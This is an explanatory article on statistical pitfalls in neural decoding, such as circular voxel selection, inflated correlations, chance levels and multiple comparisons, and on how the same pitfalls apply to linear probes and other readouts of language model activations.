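# Methodological Pitfalls of Neural Decoding and Their Counterparts in Reading Language Models

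## What does it mean to decode something from a brain or a language model?

Neural decoding means predicting what a person sees, hears, remembers or intends from recordings of their brain. For example, a researcher records a person's brain activity while they look at pictures, then trains a statistical model, called a decoder, to predict from the activity which picture was on the screen. The researcher then tests whether the decoder can identify the picture from new recordings alone. Neuroscientists have built decoders for brain scans since around 2000, and have learned, often from errors in published work, how a decoder can score well for reasons that have little to do with the mental content it seems to detect.

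Researchers now apply nearly the same statistical methods to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. They record the numbers that the network computes as it turns a prompt into a reply, and use them to predict a target such as the language of a passage, the truth of a statement or the presence of a plan. Whether the errors of brain decoding carry over depends on what researchers record, what they predict from it, and what they conclude when the predictions are accurate.

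### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual instrument for studies of healthy volunteers, measures changes in blood oxygen rather than nerve impulses. When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there. Haemoglobin has slightly different magnetic properties with and without oxygen, and the scanner detects the difference. The signal lags the neural activity by several seconds and blurs together events that happen close in time.

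It is also coarse in space. A scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, often about 3 mm wide, and returns one number per voxel for each scan. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* says a voxel contains about a million brain cells, while *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* gives about 40,000 neurons for a typical voxel in primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. On either estimate, each number covers tens of thousands of cells or more. Heat in the electronics, breathing and drifting attention add noise.

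Electrodes inside the skull give a much sharper signal, but from far fewer people. Most of them are patients with drug-resistant epilepsy, whose surgeons implant electrodes to find where the seizures start. Some electrodes lie in grids or strips on the surface of the cortex, and others run deep into the tissue. Both kinds record local field potentials, which, according to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, reflect large populations of neurons across several cubic millimetres. Fine microwires can isolate single neurons. *The Potential of Stereotactic-EEG for Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that surface grids have millimetre and millisecond resolution and usually stay in place for only one or two weeks. Clinical needs determine where electrodes go. In *Neural interactions in the human frontal cortex dissociate reward and punishment learning*, a study of sixteen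 patients, each person had between 5 and 17 depth electrodes at sites that doctors had chosen solely on clinical grounds, and activity between those sites was not recorded.

### Training a decoder and testing it

The older way to analyse a brain scan tests each voxel separately for whether it responds more in one condition than in another. Multivariate pattern analysis, the family of methods behind most fMRI decoding, analyses voxels together. Tong and Pratte (2012), in *Decoding Patterns of Human Brain Activity*, illustrate the advantage with two voxels and two conditions. Either voxel alone separates the conditions poorly, because its responses in the two conditions overlap. But when each trial is plotted as a point, with one voxel's response on each axis, the two clouds of points can lie side by side along a diagonal, and a straight line separates them well. With thousands of voxels, the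 line becomes a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A linear classifier defines that hyperplane with a weight for each voxel and a threshold. It multiplies each voxel's response by its weight, adds up the products, and assigns the label "face" if the sum is above the threshold or "house" if it is below. A fitting procedure chooses the weights that work best on a set of labelled trials.

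A decoder's accuracy on the trials used to fit it means very little. Suppose a researcher has 200 trials and 2,000 voxels. Unless the data are degenerate, some hyperplane will separate the trials perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. The researcher must therefore test the decoder on trials kept out of training. In cross-validation, the researcher trains the decoder on all scanning runs but one, tests it on the remaining run, and repeats this until every run has served as the test. The test trials count as held-out data only if they played no part in fitting the decoder or choosing any of its settings, which can be hard to ensure in practice.

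The resulting accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. The simplest is chance level, the score that guessing would reach, which is 50% for two equally common labels and 12.5% for eight. If one of two labels is more common, always guessing that label beats 50%, so the baseline must be higher. Small samples can also produce high scores by luck. On 40 test trials with two equally common labels, random guessing would get 60% or more right about 13% of the time. Researchers therefore often run a permutation test, in which they repeat the analysis many times with shuffled labels and count how often it scores as high as it did with the real ones. In *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, a classifier had to determine which of two striped patterns a macaque was looking at. In one of the two animals, it was right 66.1% of the time using activity from primary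 visual cortex, a score that shuffled labels almost never matched. Using activity from a nearby visual area called V3, it was right 57.5% of the time, which is above 50% but fell just short of significance in the same kind of test.

*Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) is an early example of the whole procedure. The researchers scanned six people while they looked at pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes and bottles, and at scrambled nonsense pictures. Each person completed twelve runs, each with one 24-second block per category. The researchers split the runs into odd and even ones and, for each half, estimated each category's response pattern across the object-sensitive voxels on the underside of the temporal lobe. They then compared the categories in pairs. A comparison counted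 as a correct identification if, for example, the even-run face pattern correlated better with the odd-run face pattern than with the odd-run house pattern.

The decoder picked the correct category in 96% of pairwise comparisons, where chance is 50%. When the correct category had to beat all seven others at once, accuracy was 83%, where chance is 12.5%. The same recordings therefore give two different accuracies, and each is hard to interpret without its chance level. These figures are also averages, and accuracy varied by category. In the eight-way test, it was 100% for faces, houses and scrambled pictures, but 67% for bottles and scissors.

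At the time, some researchers held that particular patches of this cortex specialise in faces or in places. To test this, Haxby and colleagues removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 94%, so information about faces evidently extended well beyond the "face" patch. They also checked whether the patterns merely reflected the brightness or contrast of the photographs. Using data from an earlier experiment with three categories, they matched responses to photographs with responses to line drawings, and again identified the category in 96% of comparisons.

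A few years later, Kamitani and Tong used fMRI to decode the tilt of striped patterns from primary visual cortex. Differences in tilt preference had seemed too fine for fMRI to detect, because cells that prefer different tilts sit less than a millimetre apart. But individual voxels had slight biases toward one tilt or another, and a classifier that pooled many voxels predicted the tilt well, though each was of little use alone.

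### The same procedure in a language model

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and it updates this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds the result to what is already there:

h(next layer, position t) = h(this layer, position t) + the layer's output at t

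This running total is the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as a memory that all layers share. At the first layer, the vector contains little beyond the identity of the current token (a word or word piece). At the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix gives a score for every possible next token. The vector at one layer and one position is an activation, the counterpart of the pattern of voxels in brain decoding. *J-Space* (2026), an article explaining the paper, uses a small open model with 34 layers for its demonstrations, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields 3,400 activations.

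A probe is a decoder for activations, usually a linear one. To find out whether a layer carries information about the language of a passage, a researcher collects passages in Spanish and in other languages, stores the activation h from a chosen layer and position for each, and fits

P(Spanish | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, b sets the threshold, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The probe computes the same kind of weighted sum as the fMRI classifier, but over activations instead of voxels. The same precautions apply, since a probe can also fit a few hundred random labels perfectly when the activation vector has several thousand entries. Studies of probes often report the AUROC instead of accuracy. The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and chance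 is 0.5.

Two other kinds of readout need no labels from the researcher. A lens turns an intermediate activation into scores over the model's vocabulary, producing a ranked list of words. A verbaliser is a language model trained or prompted to describe another model's activation in sentences. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains one version, in which a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and the description is graded by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

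### Four claims behind one accuracy figure

Suppose the Spanish probe is right on 95% of held-out passages. This shows that the language can be predicted from the activation, for passages like those in the test. People might also take it to show that the model represents the language, that it uses this information, or that it would name the language if asked, but each of these claims needs separate evidence.

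Representation is the hardest of these terms to define, partly because neuroscientists use the word in more than one sense. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, use a strict definition in which a pattern of activity represents something if its function is to convey information about it to other regions, which use that information to produce successful behaviour. Many decoding studies use a looser sense, in which the information only has to be present in an accessible form. It helps to keep this weaker claim separate from the claim that the brain uses the information.

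Even the weaker claim requires more than accurate prediction. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a decoder that distinguishes one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. It should succeed on recordings from the retina, because the two pictures produce different patterns of light, though nobody thinks the retina categorises animals. A decoder trained on many pictures of cats and dogs can still memorise those particular pictures. The result begins to suggest that the region separates the two categories only when the decoder also works on pictures of cats and dogs that were not in its training set.

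The decoder's power also matters. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, point out that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear classifier could tell faces from houses using retinal activity alone, by doing the processing that the visual system spreads over several later stages. This is the main argument for linear decoders in both fields. If a weighted sum is enough to decode the information, a single downstream neuron, or a single unit in a later layer, could in principle extract it too. The argument doesn't show that any neuron or unit does so. People often infer that decodable information is strong evidence of representation. *Decoding the Brain* calls this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argues that it is false.

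To show that a system uses the information, researchers have to change the activity and observe the effect on behaviour, a test that Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) describe for brains. This test is easy to run in a language model. In one of the Anthropic experiments, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The prompt doesn't contain the word "spider", but the researchers used a lens to read "spider" from the middle layers. When they replaced the spider component of the activation with the corresponding "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. The change showed that the model was using the spider information, which an accurate spider probe could not have shown by itself.

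Whether the system would report the information is a separate question, as another experiment from the same work shows. The researchers gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a passage in Spanish without naming the language, and swapped the lens's "Spanish" component for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. So the model had information about the language in at least two forms. It used one to answer explicit questions about the language and the other, which the swap left intact, to keep writing in Spanish. A probe for Spanish might read either form, or a mixture, and its accuracy would not show which.

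Tong and Pratte observe that retinal activity would stay robust in a person under anaesthesia or in a deep coma, so a decoder could identify a picture that the person could not see or describe. They reserve the phrase "mind reading" for decoding private content, such as an imagined scene. They call decoding a visible picture "brain reading", since anyone could get the same answer by looking at the picture.

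Reverse inference means concluding that a mental process occurred because a signal associated with it appeared. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, divides it into a predictive form, where the signal reliably indicates the process, and a functional form, where the signal is supposed to be the mechanism that carries out the process. Weiskopf argues that many decoding studies make the functional claim with evidence that supports only the predictive one.

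### Decoding to predict and decoding to explain

For some purposes, the predictive claim is enough. If an implant reliably produces the words intended by a person who has lost the ability to speak, it hardly matters to that person whether the decoder uses plans for moving the tongue or some by-product of those plans. That distinction is the main concern for a scientist who wants to know how the brain plans speech.

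Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, trace much of the field's confusion to mixing these two aims. Their example is a 2006 competition in Pittsburgh. Entrants had to predict from fMRI data how viewers had rated film segments for objects, locations, sounds and emotions, and one stated goal was to advance understanding of how the brain represents experience. The winners were data scientists who said they knew little about the brain. Their predictions were excellent, but when they mapped the voxels behind them, many lay in the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, which contain no neurons. The decoder had probably picked up head movements and changes in breathing or pulse that accompanied events in the film. In 2007 the organisers added a separate prize for contributions to neuroscience.

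Practical use and interpretation also require different standards. A decoder for practical use has to be accurate, but it can use any signal that will still be present when people rely on it. Hebart and Baker say that even a non-neural signal should be included in the prediction if it is present in all the relevant data. For interpretation, accuracy slightly above chance is enough if it is reliable, but the result is invalid if the decoder relies on head movement, even when that movement always accompanies the stimulus. The macaque classifier's 66% accuracy would be far too low for a communication device, but it is good evidence that visual cortex carries information about tilt.

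Work on language models has the same split. A company that wants to block dangerous requests can train a probe on activations and judge it by how many dangerous requests it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks. If the probe is responding to a few telltale words, this becomes a problem for the company only when users change their wording. The claim that a model "knows" a request is dangerous is an interpretation, and a probe that responds to telltale words doesn't support it, even if users never change their wording.

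### Encoding models

Decoders run from activity to stimulus. An encoding model runs the other way and predicts the activity from a description of the stimulus. Naselaris and colleagues use an experiment by Kay and others in which people in a scanner viewed a long series of natural photographs. The researchers described each photograph by a large set of features, each recording how much striped structure of a given orientation and fineness it had at a given place. They then used linear regression to estimate how strongly each feature drove each voxel:

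r = Hᵀf(s) + noise

Here s is the photograph, f(s) is its list of features, H is the matrix of estimated weights, and r is the pattern of voxel responses. Such a model can also decode. To identify which of 120 new photographs had produced a measured response, the researchers predicted the response to each photograph and picked the one whose prediction best matched the measurement.

Encoding and decoding models are equally good for showing that a region carries some information about a variable, but only an encoding model can fully describe the region's responses. An encoding model that predicts all the activity except the noise accounts for everything the region does in response to the stimuli tested. A decoder cannot do this because, as Naselaris and colleagues note, there is no limit to the number of things that someone might decode from the same activity. Even if object category can be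 decoded perfectly, size, colour or position might be decoded just as well. Decoders have the clear advantage that a researcher can compare their outputs with a person's actual choices and see whether both are wrong in the same cases. Most probes are decoding models, so a successful probe for one property does not show how many others could be decoded from the same layer.

Decoder weights are also easy to misread, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain with an example of two voxels. The first voxel records a signal plus noise, x₁ = s + n, and the second records only the same noise, x₂ = n. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The second voxel contains no information about the stimulus, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, so a map of the weights would mark it as important. The same algebra applies to a probe, whose weight vector w need not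 point along the direction in which the network encodes the variable.

### Where brains and networks differ

A scanner records different patterns when a person sees the same picture twice, whereas a network given the same text twice produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. (Chatbots vary their replies because the software picks each next word partly at random after the activations are computed.) Noise makes errors in brain decoding ambiguous. If a decoder is right 70% of the time, the categories may overlap in that brain region, or the region may separate them perfectly but be poorly measured. A probe's errors cannot come from measurement noise. But noise in a brain recording also hides many weak and irrelevant traces of the kind a probe can easily detect in a network, so high accuracy is easier to achieve in a network.

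Brain data are scarce, while data from a language model are easy to collect in large amounts. Scientific American's *AI Can Re-create What You See from a Brain Scan* describes one of the larger brain datasets, for which eight people viewed 10,000 images over a year. A decoder trained on such data works only for the person who supplied them. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, consider it impractical to collect brain data covering the full range of what people can perceive or think. A simple classifier can return only the categories it was trained on. A language model can process a million prompts, and every copy of it has the same weights. Probes are still specific to the network they were trained on, because other models arrange their activations differently.

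A recording from a network is also complete, whereas an fMRI voxel combines the activity of many neurons and implanted electrodes cover only the areas where surgeons place them. But complete recordings increase the risk of selective reporting, because a researcher with thousands of activations per prompt can try a probe at every layer and position and publish the best one.

The largest difference is in the experiments researchers can run after decoding succeeds. Neuroscientists can stimulate or silence brain tissue, but in people they do so mostly where doctors have already implanted an electrode for clinical reasons, and the current affects many cells at once. In a language model, a researcher can overwrite one component of one activation, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun the same prompt.

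## What happens when the same data select the result and test it?

A brain scan contains far more voxels than researchers want to analyse in detail, so they usually select a subset. Often they choose voxels that respond more in one condition than in another, then measure the response in those voxels. If they use the same data for both steps, the analysis is circular, an error also known as double dipping. Every measurement contains both signal and noise, so selecting voxels that show an effect favours those whose noise happens to resemble it. Measuring the effect in the same data then counts that noise as evidence.

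### A false effect in a real region

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated the error on data whose true content they knew. They simulated a scan of 30 × 30 × 20 voxels with four conditions, A to D. A block of 100 voxels at the centre responded equally to A and B and not at all to C and D, and they added noise everywhere. They then analysed the data as many published studies did:

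1. Compare A with D at every voxel, and keep only clusters that pass a threshold corrected for the number of tests.
2. Average the signal over the voxels in the cluster.
3. Test whether this average differs between A and B.

The true difference between A and B was zero, so a test at the 5% level should have been significant in about 5 of 100 simulations, but it was significant in 20. A test at the 1% level was significant in 9.

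The search had found the right region, but noise had partly determined which voxels were included at its edges. A borderline voxel was more likely to be selected if noise had raised its response to A, while noise in its response to B made no difference. The region's average response to A was therefore too high. When the researchers used separate data to define the region, the distortion disappeared. A stricter selection threshold would not have fully solved the problem. Correcting for multiple tests limits how often a search finds a region where there is none (the error that a brain scan of a dead salmon later made famous), but it doesn't stop noise from affecting which borderline voxels are selected.

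Selection can bias a test even when it uses a different comparison from the one being tested. Suppose a researcher picks voxels that respond strongly to A and B together, then tests A against B. If B had fewer trials, its average is noisier, so noise tends to inflate the selected voxels' responses to B more than their responses to A, which biases the test against A.

### Decoding random numbers

The same paper shows how selecting voxels affects a decoder. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the runs to select voxels in inferior temporal cortex that differed between any two conditions. They split the data only after this selection, training a decoder on the odd runs and testing it on the even ones. The decoder identified both the object's category and the task with more than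 90% accuracy.

They then put random numbers through the same analysis and got equivalent results. Splitting the data into odd and even runs didn't prevent this, because they had already chosen voxels that lined up with the labels in both halves. When they selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy at decoding the task also fell to chance, while accuracy at decoding the object's category fell to about 75% and stayed significant. The original analysis had made both results look equally solid, though the task result was an artefact and the category result was real but exaggerated.

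Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. The conclusions of those 57 papers are not necessarily false, because the researchers counted a paper even if only a side analysis was circular, and they could not tell how much the circularity distorted the results.

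### The dispute over "voodoo correlations"

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, came to the problem through numbers that looked too good. Studies were reporting correlations of 0.8 or 0.9 between activity somewhere in the brain and a score for personality or emotion. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and distress at social rejection. Both kinds of measurement are noisy, and noise weakens a correlation:

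observed r = true r × √(reliability of the brain measure × reliability of the score)

Reliability here means how closely repeated measurements of the same people agree. Vul and colleagues took 0.7 as a generous figure for fMRI and 0.8 for questionnaires. At those reliabilities, even a perfect underlying relationship would give an expected correlation of about 0.74.

Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had computed their correlations, and received answers for 53. In 28 of those papers, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the score, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. To show what this procedure can do, Vul and colleagues compared temperature readings from an Alaskan island with the prices of 3,315 securities over ten trading days. The securities that passed their threshold had an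 average correlation of −0.87 with the temperatures.

Circular selection can also create a false difference between groups. In one study, activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, and the pattern was reversed in the posterior superior temporal sulcus. But the insula site came from a search of the men's data, and the other site from a search of the women's. Selection had raised only one group's correlation at each site, and random numbers could have produced the same contrast.

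Some of the criticised researchers replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, 2009). They argued that the studies made only one inference, about where a correlation existed, by testing every voxel and correcting for the number of tests. On this view, the published coefficients merely described what the test had found. Their simulation suggested that noise alone would rarely produce such large correlations in samples of typical size, and they put the average inflation at about 0.12. In Lehrer's interview *In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*, Lieberman accepted that there was "likely" some inflation, but said that most studies are meant to establish where in the brain a relationship occurs rather than how strong it is.

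In *Reply to comments* (2009), Vul and colleagues conceded that they had been too casual in treating correlations above 0.74 as impossible, since a small sample can exceed that figure by luck. They also agreed that a properly corrected search shows that some correlation exists. But they rejected the estimate of 0.12 for the inflation, because the inflation varies unpredictably from study to study and comparing averages across studies cannot measure it. They knew of only one reanalysis with independent data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56. Squaring those figures gives the share of variation explained, which dropped from about 66% to 31%. They also quoted papers that had relied on the size of the correlations, including one that reported nearly five times as much explanatory power for brain activity as for a questionnaire.

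So the studies' claims about location could still be right if they had corrected properly for multiple tests, but the published strengths of the correlations could not. The statisticians Lindquist and Gelman argued much the same in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, writing that a significant result can stand while the correlation reported with it is "radically inflated". This matters for decoders because accuracy, like a correlation, measures strength, so a researcher who reports that a probe reaches 95% accuracy cannot defend that figure by saying that only the location mattered.

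### How test labels leak into cross-validation

Cross-validation protects a result only if it covers every step that uses the labels. Suppose a researcher has 40 trials, half labelled "face" and half "house", and 10,000 features that are all pure noise. The researcher tests each feature on all 40 trials and keeps those that differ between the labels at p < 0.001. About ten will pass by chance, each with a correlation of at least 0.5 with the labels across the 40 trials.

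The researcher now runs cross-validation on the ten selected features, training on 36 trials and testing on the other four each time. Training never uses the labels of the four test trials. But the researcher already used those labels in choosing the features, so each feature tends to indicate the correct label on the test trials too. A decoder that adds up the ten features should classify more than 90% of the held-out trials correctly, but its accuracy on new trials would be 50%.

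The mistake predates brain scanning. In 1950 the psychologist Edward Cureton selected test questions that appeared to predict a random outcome, then measured the test's validity on the same data. The measured validity was high, and Vul and colleagues quote Cureton's verdict of "Baloney!" on all such figures. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) cites a 2002 study by Ambroise and McLachlan that found severe bias from the same mistake in gene expression research. It also credits Varma and Simon (2006) with showing that researchers who choose between models need nested cross-validation to get an unbiased estimate.

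Nested cross-validation puts one round of cross-validation inside another. With five folds, it works like this:

1. Set aside a fifth of the items as the outer test set.
2. Use ordinary cross-validation on the remaining four-fifths to score every candidate setting, such as each layer of a network or each choice of features.
3. Pick the best setting, refit the decoder on all four-fifths, and score it once on the outer test set.
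4. Repeat with each of the other fifths as the outer test set, and average the five scores.

In nested cross-validation, researchers have to select features from scratch in every fold. Different folds may therefore use different voxels or layers, and the average score describes the whole procedure rather than any one layer. It also can't correct the bias introduced when a researcher runs ten different nested analyses and publishes only the best.

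Some studies of language models already work this way. *Where meaning lives* (2026), which looks for the layers that carry psychological properties of words, trains its probes with nested five-fold cross-validation on 4,000 words.

### The best of 400 probes

A researcher who trains a probe has to choose a layer, a token position, a strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) and sometimes a decision threshold and a prompt wording. Any of these choices becomes circular if the researcher picks the option with the best test score and then reports that score. Choosing a token position resembles choosing a time window in a recording of brain waves, and Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, warn against fitting such windows to the data after the fact.

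The size of the error is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a model has 40 layers, and a researcher tries ten token positions at each, for 400 probes in all. None of the activations carries any information about the target, so each probe guesses. The test set has 100 items, half of them positive. The standard deviation of each probe's accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

If the 400 scores are independent, the highest will lie on average about three standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

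0.50 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.65

If a single probe is chosen in advance, 65 correct out of 100 is strong evidence, since chance alone produces a score that high less than 0.2% of the time. But if a researcher tries 400 probes that all perform at chance, at least one will score that high about half the time. If the researcher then tests the best probe on 100 new items, its expected score is 50 correct.

The inflation shrinks as the test set grows. With 10,000 items, each score's standard deviation is 0.005, and the best of the 400 probes should score about 0.515. The inflation also shrinks when the probes make the same mistakes. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to do so because each layer only adds to the residual stream, which leaves the activations similar. If every pair of the 400 scores had a correlation of 0.9, the expected best score on 100 items would be about 0.55 instead of 0.65. The inflation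 is also smaller if one layer is far better than the rest, since luck then has little influence on which layer scores highest.

A network gives the same activations every time it reads the same text, so the luck comes from which items happen to be in the test set. One remedy from neuroscience therefore has to change. Vul and colleagues suggested selecting voxels on half of the scanning runs and measuring the effect on the other half. This works even if both halves show the same pictures, because the measurement noise differs. Running a language model twice on the same prompts only copies the data, so a researcher needs new prompts to measure the effect.

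### How large the bias is in practice

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured the bias directly. They trained probes on 12 layers of each of 16 language models to detect properties such as a word's last letter, using eleven tasks with 800 examples each. They divided the examples into three folds, with no word in more than one fold, and chose the layer for each fold using the other two. Picking the layer with the best overall score instead would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. That is less than the increase of about 0.03 expected from 12 independent probes guessing between two answers on 800 items, which is consistent with layers overlapping or with some being clearly better than others.

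A larger effect appears in Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, a study of neural networks trained on brain-wave recordings rather than text. The researchers trained a probe at each stage of a network and defined a selection penalty:

penalty = best test score of any stage − test score of the stage that did best on validation data

Researchers hold back validation data to make choices like this one. The penalty averaged 0.034 over 36 comparisons and reached 0.191 in one of them. In 9 of the 36, whether an inner stage outperformed the network's final output depended on the method of selection. The penalty somewhat overstates the role of luck, because it also counts cases where the stage chosen on validation data really was worse. Some of the study's benchmarks also test on only two or four people, so validation and test data can differ substantially.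 But a shift of 0.03 can matter even when it is small relative to the score, because researchers often compare a probe with something else, such as another layer or the model's own answers.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) shows how much such a comparison can depend on the setting. The researchers added an artificial signal to a model's activations and compared how well a probe and the model's own answers could locate it. At one common setting, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%, as if the model held information it could not report. But when the researchers chose the layer and strength of the signal to suit the model's answers, the answers were right 89.6% of the time. They chose these settings using two random seeds and scored them on a third. They also disclose that they picked the fixed setting for their main analysis after seeing the results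 across settings.

At least one study of language models has chosen layers by test score. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trains probes on medical facts in textbook wording and tests them on other styles of writing. For its main results, it picks the layer with the highest AUROC on the held-out facts, separately for each model and style. On average, the probes lose 0.095 of AUROC when the style changes. The paper also reports a loss of 0.160 when the layer is chosen using textbook validation data alone. The main results therefore make the probes look more robust than they would be for a user who had only textbook examples. Part of the difference may be real, since examples in the new style can help to identify a layer that works better there.

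Other studies avoid the problem by choosing layers on training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers of a model by cross-validation on the study's training set, and notes that an earlier probe study by McKenzie and others also selected its layer on training data. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which covers detecting false statements by language models, ranks layers in the same way and averages the probes from the best few, so that less depends on identifying the single best layer.

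These examples show that researchers know about the risk, but not how often it affects published results. There seems to be no survey of probing papers like those that Vul and Kriegeskorte carried out for fMRI. Picking a probe by its test score introduces the bias, which should be worst when the test set is small and the search is wide, for example when a researcher has only a few dozen examples of a rare behaviour and tries every layer and token position.

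### Choosing which readouts to show

Selection can mislead readers even when every reported result is accurate. Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish this selective reporting from biased estimates, and it is the greater danger when a paper shows examples. A lens gives one list of words per activation, so a 100-token prompt can yield 3,400 lists. If each list had a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking strikingly apt by coincidence, a researcher could expect three or four such lists from a single prompt. All would be genuine outputs of the lens, but readers would learn little about the rest from a figure that showed only those. Choosing the best of several images reconstructed from a brain scan creates the same problem.

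One safeguard is to choose the examples before seeing how they turn out. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) does this in nine case studies of features, which are components of a network's activity that researchers hope to match with a meaning. The researchers picked features at random, traced which earlier features fed into each one, and used this to guess what it responded to, without looking at the text that activated it. They guessed, for instance, that one feature responded to semicolons in bracketed citations. They worked blind because a researcher who can see the right answer may ignore the misleading explanations that a faulty method produces, and so trust the method too much.

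## What score would a decoder reach if the system did not compute the variable?

A decoder's score on fresh data, with no circular selection, can still mislead if researchers compare it with the wrong baseline. The usual baseline is chance level, but a decoder can score above chance by luck, or because the variable can be decoded from the stimulus itself, before the brain or network has processed it.

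### A dead salmon in the scanner

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an fMRI study of one dead salmon. The researchers showed it photographs of people in social situations, asked it to judge what each person was feeling, and tested every voxel for a difference between photographs and rest. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed a threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

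When there is no effect anywhere, a threshold of 0.001 lets through about one voxel in a thousand, or about eight in a search of this size. False positives also tend to cluster, because neighbouring voxels share noise and because the researchers had smoothed the images, as is common practice, so a cluster is weaker evidence of an effect than it looks.

One standard correction limits the probability of even a single false positive in the whole search. Its simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 8,064, or about 0.000006. The other standard correction limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. The researchers applied a correction of each kind, and no voxel passed either, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that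 193 of 260 fMRI papers from 2008 in *NeuroImage* had corrected for multiple tests, as had 15 of 25 in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*.

An abstract in Vanderbilt University School of Medicine's *Department of Biostatistics Seminar/Workshop Series* (2013) objects that a similar finding in a dead minnow would have survived the correction. A smaller fish fills fewer voxels, so the corrected threshold is more lenient. With 50 voxels, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.001, the same as the uncorrected threshold used for the salmon. The objection is fair, because a correction limits how often false positives occur but cannot show whether a particular result is one. Readers know the salmon result is false because they know the fish was dead.

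Researchers who search a language model with probes need the same correction. For 400 probes, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 400 = 0.000125. On 100 test items with two equally common labels, a probe must get at least 69 right to meet that threshold.

### Small samples

Even a single decoder, chosen in advance, can score well above chance on noise. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) generated 100 sets of random numbers, divided each into two arbitrary classes, and trained three common classifiers with ten-fold cross-validation. With fewer than 100 samples, accuracy sometimes reached 70%. With four classes, where chance is 25%, it sometimes reached 50%. Repeating the cross-validation up to 20 times barely helped, and testing on one sample at a time made the scores more variable. The researchers found much the same in brain recordings from eight people, using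 activity from before each trial's stimulus or movement, when there was nothing to decode.

If each test trial is an independent guess among c equally likely labels, the probability of getting at least z of n trials right is

P(z or more) = Σ C(n, i) × (1/c)^i × (1 − 1/c)^(n − i), summed from i = z to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. For 20 trials and two labels, the probability of 14 or more correct is 5.8%, and of 15 or more, 2.1%. A score of 70% is therefore not significant at the 5% level, while 75% is. Combrisson and Jerbi give the accuracy that a two-class decoder has to exceed at that level as 62.5% for 40 trials, 58% for 100 and 53.6% for 500.

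Cross-validation breaks the assumption of independent guesses, because each trial also helps to train the decoders that classify the other trials. In an extreme case, this can lower the chance level to 0%. Suppose there are ten trials of each label, one trial is left out at a time, and the decoder learns only which label is more common in its training set. The training set always contains nine trials with the omitted trial's label and ten with the other, so the decoder always guesses the wrong label.

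A permutation test avoids this problem because each shuffle goes through the same cross-validation. If k out of B shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. On the random data, Combrisson and Jerbi got similar thresholds from permutation tests and the binomial formula, though the permutation tests were slightly stricter for small samples.

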